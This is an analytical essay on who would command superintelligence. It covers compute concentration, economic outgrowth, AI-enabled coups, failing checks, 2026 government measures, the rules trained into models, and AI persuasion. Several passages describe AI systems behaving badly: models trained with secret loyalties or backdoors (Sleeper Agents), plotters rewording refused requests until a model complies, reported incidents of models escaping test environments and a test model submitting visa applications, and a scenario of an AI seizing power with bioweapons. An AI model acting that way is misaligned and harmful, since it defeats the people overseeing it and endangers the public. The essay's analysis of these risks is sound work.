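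China's share looks slightly larger when measured by electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11% and assumes it will reach 15% by 2031. The outlook for Chinese chip production is worse. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Smuggling makes up for some of the shortfall, and trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering China through Malaysia.

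The American lead also depends on a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Anything that stopped TSMC's factories would hurt the leader too, although it would keep the chips it already had.

In the United States, the companies with the best models are mostly not the ones with the most hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the world's AI computing power still goes to uses outside the top laboratories, though Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years. It is therefore easier today to predict which country will lead at the start of an intelligence explosion than which company will.

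### From better software to a larger economy

Even a country with much better AI would still need factories, energy and materials. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) looks for a peaceful route from leadership in AI to world dominance. Once AI and robots can do every kind of work, a country can spend its output on more AI workers, whose output pays for still more of them, so its growth rate keeps rising. The essay describes this with

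Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where *Y₀* is the economy's output at the start and *k* is a constant. This is the same kind of curve as 1 ÷ (T − t), except that a larger economy has an earlier *T*. Take two blocs that begin with 60% and 40% of world output, and suppose the larger one would reach its *T* in ten years. The smaller one would then need 15. After nine years the larger bloc would produce 86% of world output, and after 9.9 years it would produce 98%. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth nearly this much, as Forethought acknowledges.

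Trade can keep an early leader from pulling ahead, because countries that trade freely grow together. The US produces about a quarter of world output, and if all countries had the same technology, a trading bloc of all the others would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain relative to the rest of the world would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

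Cutting off trade with other countries would be expensive for the leader, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought considers a scenario in which a break in trade reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the remaining output, and if its economy then doubled at least once a year, it would soon recover. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

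Copying is a more serious problem for the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the US for decades by adopting technology that already existed. And most of the world's workers and factories are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. In Forethought's example, American AI teaches workers in German factories to build robots, and the new robots are then in Germany. For the US to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many such sales, even though its companies would object and the country would give up some prosperity.

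Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a US-led coalition is the most likely to try this, by extending today's controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. Members of a coalition would have to worry about a further split, because once 51 equal partners have left 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology might hold the coalition together. If the leader were a single country, its government could forbid a split.

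Resources in space could make a temporary lead much harder to reverse. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep that share even after others had copied its technology. It is unclear whether a country could claim a larger share of this energy than it has of the world economy, since others would see what was happening and might be strong enough to object.

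A single company would have a much harder time. Forethought imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company's machines could double their number every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, but if doubling took a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion worth by then. Forethought at first thought monthly doubling unlikely. It later called fast doubling more plausible, because the company would already have the much stronger AI that follows a software explosion. The company would also need the government not to intervene.

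### Whether everyone else could defend themselves

Forethought deliberately leaves war out of its analysis. Rivals might attack or sabotage a country that was about to outgrow them, and a leader with better weapons might attack its rivals before outgrowing them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an ending in which an AI kills almost everyone. It secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030 and then triggers them. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though people in the same scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. The AI in the story is misaligned, but the objection applies equally to a person who controls an obedient AI.

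Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold. Tests that tell people as soon as they are infected might cut it threefold, and modestly boosting the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The numbers are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the three measures don't overlap.

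In cybersecurity, he expects defenders to win in the end, because developers with good AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He admits that this is more optimistic than the usual view among experts, and that an attacker would do well at first if it alone had a superintelligent bug-finder. He also wants people to have their own AI to warn them of manipulation, starting with the politicians and officials who make the important decisions. None of these defences has to be perfect, because an attacker that already has a strong position may not want to risk that position on an attack with a good chance of partly failing.

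Timing is a problem for this argument because cleaner air requires equipment in millions of buildings. A country three months behind could know how to make all of it and still not have installed it. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit some lamps and filters. That is reasonable if the second-strongest AI has factories too. His argument also depends on the leader not being able to control local police and security forces everywhere, hack everyone's defences at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. A large enough lead might allow it to do all three.

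Buterin accepts that defence becomes unrealistic when one side gets very far ahead, so he wants governments to let AI capabilities spread widely enough for others to keep up. The route to dominance that Forethought describes depends on preventing that spread. A leading government could choose either policy after a takeoff had begun, so its initial share of the world's chips would not be enough to predict whether it became dominant.

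## Who gives the orders inside companies and states

Someone could correctly forecast which company or country will dominate and still not know who inside it will instruct the superintelligence. A company has a board, a chief executive, engineers and investors. A state has a president or prime minister, a legislature, courts and an army. These people and institutions can disagree, and an outsider may have no idea who would win.

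Command over an AI system can come from four sources. Legal authority is the recognized right to decide what the system does. Practical access means holding the passwords, the machines and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Armed force lets someone take the machines or threaten the people who run them. The fourth source is the rules that developers train into a model about whose instructions to follow and which to refuse.

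Suppose the board of a leading AI company dismisses its chief executive, who disputes the vote. The board has the legal authority, but two engineers loyal to the chief executive hold the passwords needed to change the model. The president distrusts both sides and sends troops to the data centre. The company has also trained the model to stop work on its successor until a safety committee approves, and the committee hasn't met. The board, the chief executive, the president and the committee each have some control over the system.

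Which of them prevails depends partly on timing. A court might confirm the board's decision within weeks. If the troops let them in, the engineers might need only days to retrain the model to ignore the committee. The troops can stop the work immediately, but they can't direct it without someone who knows the passwords. If the company rents its machines, their owner could also cut the power. In a fast takeoff, whoever has practical access in the first week may be hard to remove, because the AI can help them keep it.

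### The loss of human refusal

People who give orders usually depend on others to carry them out. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which did much to bring him back quickly. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Not everyone regards this as a success for accountability, because the employees overruled the people whose job was to oversee Altman. But the employees clearly had power despite having no formal authority over the decision, and they would have had much less of it if AI had been doing most of the research.

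A simple model shows how much the number of helpers matters. Suppose a plot to seize power needs *n* people, each with an independent chance *q* of refusing and exposing it, and suppose one exposure is enough to stop it. Then

chance that nobody refuses = (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 5%, a plot that needs 100 people has about a 0.6% chance that none of them refuses. If AI does the work of 95 of them, the chance rises to 77%. Real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers watch one another, and both obedience and mutiny can spread. Still, a plot with fewer helpers gives fewer people the chance to object.

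*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways this could happen. In the first, a head of state or a general replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader, who then no longer needs human supporters. In the second, the head of an AI project secretly trains systems to be loyal to him or her. For example, an army might buy military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. In the third, a few people in a company or government have sole use of AI that far exceeds humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

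Their safeguards target these three dangers. AI developers would write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI and oversee the leading projects more closely. They would also buy AI for critical functions from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty could not affect all of those functions.

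There is some evidence that secret loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A loyalty that had to stay hidden through years of varied use would be harder to build. Whoever built it would also have to hide the work from colleagues, though automation would make this easier by reducing the number of people involved.

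The military route would probably take longer. Soldiers can refuse orders for as long as an army needs them, and robots that could replace them would probably arrive after superintelligent software. A would-be dictator in the first months of an explosion would therefore need many willing soldiers, or have to rely on hacking and persuasion to keep unwilling ones out of the way. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, with the mission of enabling an "SI-First" military. The office's existing programmes continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

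AI systems can also refuse orders, and a well-trained system might do so more reliably than a frightened clerk. But a million copies of one model will tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so they act more like one official than a million. A plotter can also keep rephrasing the request. If a model refuses an unlawful order 99% of the time, and each new wording is an independent attempt, a plotter who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A human officer would probably report the plotter after the second or third version. An AI's refusals offer similar protection only if someone outside the plot sees them.

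Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose sharing the strongest systems, but this conflicts with keeping them away from criminals and hostile states. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organizations. Access was far from exclusive to one person, but Anthropic chose who got it. An executive order that President Trump signed the same month provides for up to 30 days of US government access to certain models before the developer releases them to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. Early access helps officials find dangers, but it also gives one branch of government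 a head start over everyone else outside the company.

A plot would also be risky for the plotters. They would have to trust their AI with the most important parts of the plan, and asking many people to check its work would increase the chance of exposure. This might deter a careful plotter, but one who went ahead anyway would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself.

### Checks that fail together

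Constitutions rely on several checks so that one can fail without causing a disaster. If three independent checks each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if all three depend on the same thing, which fails 10% of the time, they fail together a hundred times as often.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that extreme differences in ability would turn independent checks into checks of the second kind. Rost's example of checks that work today is a central bank. Even if the bank explains its reasoning poorly, its governor has to testify before the legislature, and politicians can appoint someone else. Legislators and their economists know enough to judge whether the bank has met its inflation target. If the bank were far more capable than its overseers, all three checks would be undermined for the same reason, because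 the overseers might be unable to follow its reasons, judge its testimony or tell whether it deserved a sanction.

Rost applies six tests to a hypothetical superintelligence with limited public authority, such as the power to check whether countries comply with a treaty. The tests cover legitimacy, accountability, whether humans can correct or shut down the system, whether they can contest its decisions, limits on its scope, and resilience if it fails. Rost finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might repair the failures in scope limits and resilience, but those in legitimacy and the power to contest decisions seem to Rost to need new political theory.

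This hypothetical AI holds office itself, whereas the 2021 post is about people who control an AI. The argument still applies if one person has sole use of the AI. For example, a legislature might ask a president whether the government's AI has been reading judges' private messages. The AI would draft the president's answer and keep the records that auditors inspect, and it would have more information about the experts who testify in court than they have about it. The president would formally answer to the legislature, the auditors and the court, but all three may be relying on the AI for their information.

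Rost calls a gap "radical" when it is large enough to stop existing checks from working, so the claim that checks fail under a radical gap is partly true by definition. Rost answers a related objection, that a superintelligence was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, by arguing that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while emergency powers strain the ability to correct a ruler. This is a fair defense of the tests, but it doesn't show how large the gap must be or how soon an intelligence explosion would open it.

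Some checks also require very little understanding. In Rost's account, a Roman dictator could hold office for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after dealing with a military crisis in 16 days. Anyone can tell when six months have passed, however clever the dictator is, but enforcing the limit requires someone who can remove a ruler who stays. Similarly, a court can check whether a superintelligence read a judge's messages without following every step of its reasoning, but the court needs records it can trust.

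The most important assumption is that there is only one superintelligence. Rost acknowledges that several systems checking one another could change the result. If the legislature, the courts and the opposition each had an AI as capable as the president's, the gap between them and the president might be small, even though the gap between any human and any AI was enormous. These checks would work only if the systems didn't share a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty, which is a good reason to buy them from different suppliers. The legislature would also need enough computing power to run its own system.

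Checks can weaken without anyone breaking the law. Rost describes how a legislature might keep giving a successful AI new tasks, how a crisis might push it beyond its mandate, and how unclear boundaries between tasks might let its role grow. Each step could have popular support, so an observer watching for a coup could miss the change.

### Whether states have taken control

The 2021 post predicted that states or an international body would end up controlling superintelligence, because governments would recognize the importance of AI in time and "nationalize or oversee" promising projects. A government that nationalizes a laboratory can give it orders, while one that only oversees it may be limited to reading its reports.

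As of late November 2026, the main government measures on AI differ greatly in what they let a government force a company to do.

| Measure | What a government can compel |
|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Nothing, because it is voluntary |
| US–China dialogue, announced in September 2026 | Nothing, because it consists of talks between governments |
| Super Intelligence Force, announced in October 2026 | Nothing by itself, though its members' agencies keep their existing powers |
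| US Justice Department task force, announced in November 2026 | Compliance with existing law, through prosecutions and civil suits |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Documents, access for evaluations, restriction or withdrawal of a model, and fines |
| Existing California law | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| Proposals by a California panel, November 2026 | If enacted: independent tests, limits on using AI to design AI, and emergency shutdowns |

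The US federal measures are mostly about coordination. The accord amounts to companies policing themselves, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the White House has not presented it as a conventional regulator. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The Force did warn companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports, and one of its leaders is building a system for reporting incidents.

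Clayton has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He told CNBC that the country's existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. Those laws can make a company pay for damage, but they are much less useful for controlling what it does with a superintelligence that has not yet harmed anyone.

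The EU's powers are the strongest in the table. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, and the Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. An intelligence explosion would begin with unreleased models that improve AI inside a company, probably an American one. The Commission could make it expensive for that company to sell in Europe, but would have little power over what happened inside its laboratory.

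California comes closer to regulating what happens inside AI companies, though mostly in proposals. Two recent state laws create a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems and a registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go much further. Under them, state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would help outsiders recognize the start of an intelligence explosion. The recommendations can't become law before legislators return on 7 December.

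Even mandatory audits may depend on the companies. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories because they want to keep working with them. The panel suggested that the state could assign auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). California's attorney general also sued OpenAI that week over cyberattacks by its AI agents. The suit could make such attacks expensive for the company, but it doesn't give the state control of the agents.

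So far, the forecast has come true only in a weak sense of "oversee". It was about the period just before superintelligence, so it could still come true in full, and a frightened government could act quickly. For now, companies decide what their systems do, within laws that leave them a great deal of room. Assuming state control in 2021 would therefore have made it hard to identify who would be in command in 2026.

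If control of AI moved from a company to the federal government, it could go to the president or to Congress, or the two could compete for it. The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The Justice Department's task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges in cases involving AI, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This advance notice could prevent conflicting prosecutions, but it could also let a few appointees protect or punish a particular company. Congress may resist. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate AI companies' conduct over the previous two years.

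### Rules trained into the model

The published rules for a model's behaviour also distribute power, because they settle whose instructions the model follows when people disagree. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out a chain of command in which the company's fixed rules outrank instructions from businesses that build on the model, and those businesses usually outrank users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar hierarchy with Anthropic at the top, but it tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Automation removes workers who could refuse such orders, and Anthropic is trying to make the model refuse in their place.

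The hardest case for such rules is a president's order that may be unconstitutional. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the authority, and the government returned the mills. An AI running those mills could not simply have looked up whether to obey the order, since three justices thought it was lawful.

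Under a rule of obeying the president until a court objects, he would have held the mills for about eight weeks. That did little lasting harm in 1952. But in the earlier example where each doubling of AI software takes 80% as long as the last, the final three of ten doublings would fit into eight weeks. A president who wrongly seized a superintelligence project could be far more powerful by the time the judges ruled, and might ignore the ruling.

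If AI systems had to obey the company instead, its executives would decide what a government may do. Executives do not face elections, and they may have a large financial interest in the decision. If the systems had to refuse every disputed order, they would block many illegal seizures of power, but they could also paralyse a legitimate government in an emergency, and opponents could exploit the rule by disputing every order.

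One possible compromise is for the AI to carry on with routine work and follow disputed orders whose effects a court could reverse. Until a court had ruled, it would refuse irreversible orders, such as to arrest legislators, destroy records or retrain itself to serve one person, and it would report them to the legislature and the courts as well as to the president. This would work only if the AI could reliably recognize a real court order and somebody had decided in advance which actions count as irreversible.

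Whoever can retrain a model can also change the rules it follows. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says it has some specialized models that don't fully fit it. Published rules therefore constrain the people at the top only if outsiders can check that the model in use is the one the rules describe, and if no single person can alter it. An observer would need to know whether both conditions hold before predicting who would command the system in a crisis.

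If the AI is misaligned, none of these people reliably commands it. Small failures of this kind have already happened. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments, and Stan reports that the Super Intelligence Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A misaligned superintelligence might not follow instructions from a board that had won its lawsuit, engineers who had the right passwords, or a president whose troops surrounded the building.

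## Whether a controller's aims predict how superintelligence is used

Suppose one government or company has undisputed control of the AI, and the AI follows its instructions. According to the 2021 post, an observer could then predict how the AI would be used from the controller's values, how it makes decisions, and which ideas about AI it considers respectable. A dictator can act on a whim, whereas an alliance of states has to choose something all its members can accept. Neither is likely to choose an option it has never heard of, or one that would make it seem irrational to others.

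The way of making decisions can matter more than anyone's values, as in the post's example of deadlock. Suppose nine governments jointly control a superintelligence, and each can veto any plan for using resources beyond Earth. If each has an independent 90% chance of accepting a given plan, the plan passes only about 39% of the time. While the governments argue, companies might start claiming asteroids for themselves. An observer who knew the voting rule could predict trouble without knowing much about what any of the governments wanted. (The governments could also change the rule in an emergency, and then the prediction would fail.)

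A controller may also commit itself too early. Suppose the drafters of an AI constitution fear a future tyrant, so they permanently fix the AI's goals in the moral terms of their own day. In trying to prevent a permanently bad outcome, they make a mediocre one permanent. Observers can foresee this failure if the text is public. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends expiry dates for major new laws and institutions. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. Five years would be far too long in a fast takeoff, so Forethought also suggests that a law could expire after AI systems have done a set amount of computation.

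Good intentions don't guarantee a good outcome either. Stein-Perlman's post describes a hypothetical bargain called Earthly Utopia. Civilization would last ten billion years on Earth, and almost every life would be better than the best life anyone has lived so far, but nobody could ever use resources outside the solar system. Stein-Perlman thinks almost any group in power would gladly accept. But wiser versions of the same people, he thinks, would probably see this as the greatest catastrophe ever, because the universe has room for an astronomical number of equally wonderful planets.

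A commenter on the post doubted that people would settle for Earth, because most visions of humanity's future include spreading into space and people would learn how much more was possible as they grew richer. Stein-Perlman replied that people who already think seriously about the distant future are unusual, and that public debate about AI would probably stick to subjects like privacy and jobs. The commenter also cited the economist Robin Hanson's worry that a world government might ban distant colonies because it couldn't control them, but doubted that the desire for control would be strong enough. If Hanson is right, a government could choose something like Earthly Utopia for selfish reasons as well as kind ones.

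### When every controller would fall short

The post's remark about Google, the United States and North Korea is hard to reconcile with its main claim. If every candidate had, say, a 2% chance of using superintelligence near-optimally, knowing who won wouldn't help an observer predict whether it would be used that way.

Now suppose two candidates are equally likely to win, and the chance of near-optimal use is 5% under one and 60% under the other. The observer starts with an estimate of 32.5% and moves it up or down 27.5 points on learning the winner. Learning the winner resolves about 34% of the variance, so even this twelvefold difference is not enough for the outcome to count as "mostly determined". To reach that threshold with the worse candidate still at 5%, the better one would need a chance of about 75%.

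The standard of success matters as much as who is in control. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50%. Both are harder to reach than they sound. If the value of the future is the product of ten factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they use distant resources, a score of 90% on every factor gives only 35% of the possible value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of outcomes achieves most of the possible value.

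A lower standard could be peace and plenty for everyone alive. The table uses invented chances for two equally likely controllers, A and B.

| Standard of success | Chance under A | Chance under B | Variance resolved by learning who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal use, which neither wants | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Near-optimal use, which only B wants | 5% | 60% | 34% |
| Peace and plenty, which only B wants | 20% | 95% | 58% |
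| Peace and plenty, which both want | 98% | 98% | 0% |

Stein-Perlman's view is close to the one in the last row. Stein-Perlman writes in the post that a future with aligned superintelligence would almost certainly be wonderful by ordinary human standards. On that view, who controls superintelligence makes little difference by either standard, because nearly anyone would meet the low one and fail the high one.

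In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give a reason to think the low standard would be easy to meet. An extremely rich state might be able to give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its output. The difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% would then matter far more than the difference between giving 0.1% and giving 10%. They calculate that 5% of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. An observer would therefore need to know only whether the controller cared about other people at all, which is much easier to judge than its exact values. A cruel or completely indifferent ruler could still fail to meet the standard, as A does in the third row.

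Which standard to use is partly a moral question. Someone who thinks ten billion years of happiness on Earth would be a triumph has no reason to adopt the post's standard. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who wrote *No Easy Eutopia* with MacAskill, warns against assuming that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one must be barren. Even without its harm and pain, our world might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best future.

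The post can answer part of the objection, since it says that ideas as well as organizations determine the outcome. If every candidate would do whatever respectable opinion recommended, their chances of near-optimal use might all be 2% in one climate of opinion and 40% in another. Much of that difference would come from influence over ideas, and none from chips or armies. This version of the claim is easier to defend but harder to use, because counting chips is much easier than measuring what officials will find reasonable in a crisis.

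### Advice, reflection and wealth

Superintelligence might also change the controller's aims. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, asks whether people would come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about. Much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. A superintelligent adviser could settle many of these factual disagreements, point out plain errors in reasoning, and simulate how someone's views would develop over millions of years of thought.

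But people choose their advisers, and politicians today tend to pick ones who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it instead of whether it is wrong. A controller could choose or train an AI in the same way. Even an honest adviser might fail to make the controller understand, and Forethought compares the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People may also not care what they would believe after endless reflection. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after such reflection, they would want to spend the money on strangers.

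Reflection could also drive people apart by widening small differences in their values, just as two walkers who set off five degrees apart are less than a metre apart after ten metres but almost nine kilometres apart after a hundred kilometres. Forethought suspects that humanity has barely begun this reflection. People agree about the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who wants the greatest possible pleasure and someone who wants people to get what they prefer may want very different worlds.

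Objective moral truths might not solve this. If they exist, they may be so strange that people refuse to act on them. If they don't, people who start with different moral views have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best.

Greater wealth might change people's behaviour without changing their values. Most people care mainly about themselves and a little about others, but spending on oneself brings less and less satisfaction. Someone millions of times richer than today's decision-makers might therefore spend most of the money on others. But Forethought estimates that today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return. Selfish wants may also have no limit, since a person could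 collect galaxies or want more shrines than a rival has.

### Trade between people who want different things

People with different aims might not need to agree if they can trade. Someone content with Earthly Utopia has little use for other galaxies, so a small group that cared a lot about them could offer something in exchange for them, and both sides would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought compares this to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth but could acquire most of the coins because few other people want them as much. Superintelligence could also make trade easier by finding deals people had missed and writing unbreakable contracts.

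Trade helps less when both sides want to fill as much of the universe as possible with different things. If two groups each want to devote every galaxy to worshipping a different god, neither has much to offer the other. Threats are another danger. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does care makes concessions. Forethought warns that, on many moral views, carrying out even a small number of such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

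Despite these problems, Forethought thinks trade is a more promising route to a mostly great future than general agreement. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, but he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of these arguments. That is an average, so it could mean a small chance of an excellent future or near certainty of a much worse one.

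Trade requires somebody to trade with, so it matters how many people share power. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the best moral view and would act on it, and the people in power are a random sample. The chance that at least one of them holds that view is 0.1% with a single ruler, about 10% with a hundred people in power, and over 99.99% with ten thousand. An observer might therefore learn more by counting the people who will have a share of power than by studying the leader's opinions. (This is also a reason for rivals to agree to share power before anyone has won.)

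In a passage quoted in the comments on the LessWrong version of *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests that people who succeed in becoming global dictators are likely to be unusually manipulative and sadistic. A dictator also escapes the public criticism that has helped improve people's moral views in the past.

The commenter who quoted him was less sure. Someone who took over the world with AI might need more technical foresight and less desire to dominate people than past dictators did. AI built to persuade might also wreck public debate even if power stayed widely shared. A wise dictator could set up new ways to test their own views, but nobody else could make them do so. This safeguard would therefore depend on the dictator's wisdom, which an observer would have to establish in advance.

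### Handing the choice to a deliberation

A controller could leave the biggest questions to the long reflection that the post favours, in which people use AI to explore possible futures and argue about them before committing to anything. The controller would need only to choose a good process, or somebody else who would choose one, and could do so without knowing which future was best.

The alignment researcher Nate Soares goes further in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He argues that it shouldn't matter who does this job if they do it properly, because a good process would produce the same result whoever started it. He asks readers to imagine the Romans fixing their own morals in place 2,000 years ago. He also thinks the reflection could be short if aligned AI did much of the thinking, though he wants people to end the immediate danger first so that they don't have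 to rush.

If every controller would hand over the choice in this way, success would be predictable but would depend little on how power was distributed. Soares was optimistic partly because none of the serious alignment researchers he knew wanted to impose their own values on the future. He also expected anyone competent enough to solve alignment to be wise enough to see why that mattered. But executives and heads of government are more likely than those researchers to make the final decision, and they can use an aligned system without having solved alignment themselves.

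A controller who agreed to a deliberation could still steer it by deciding who took part, which AI advised them, and when they had to finish. If a president appointed nine of the ten members, the result might be the president's own views with much more authority behind them. MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a society that can find its way to a near-best future. Such a society would have little risk of catastrophe, keep many futures open, let many moral views flourish, and make major decisions thoughtfully. An observer could learn more from these features than from a promise to deliberate.

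### Whether AI can change a leader's mind

There is now good evidence that AI can change people's opinions, at least for a while. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

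The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

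The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to lengths and speeds similar to the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants in the first three experiments rated the proposals again. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues also could not detect any effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. They didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, though a leader might talk to an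 AI adviser every day.

The participants were also online volunteers with little at stake, not officials choosing a policy. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. A minister with experienced staff might be even harder to persuade. But a minister might trust an adviser with a long record of being right more than these participants trusted a stranger.

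An AI that argues for whatever position it is given can change a leader's mind without improving the leader's judgement. Better judgement requires people to respond more to true claims than to false ones, and in the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, they mostly didn't. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied.

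If AI advisers can do this to leaders, a controller's present aims become a less reliable guide to its later choices, which may also depend on who trained the adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill wants AI advisers to encourage political leaders to act on their better impulses instead of flattering them. Somebody has to decide which impulses are better, and in a fast takeoff that might be whoever trained the model beforehand.

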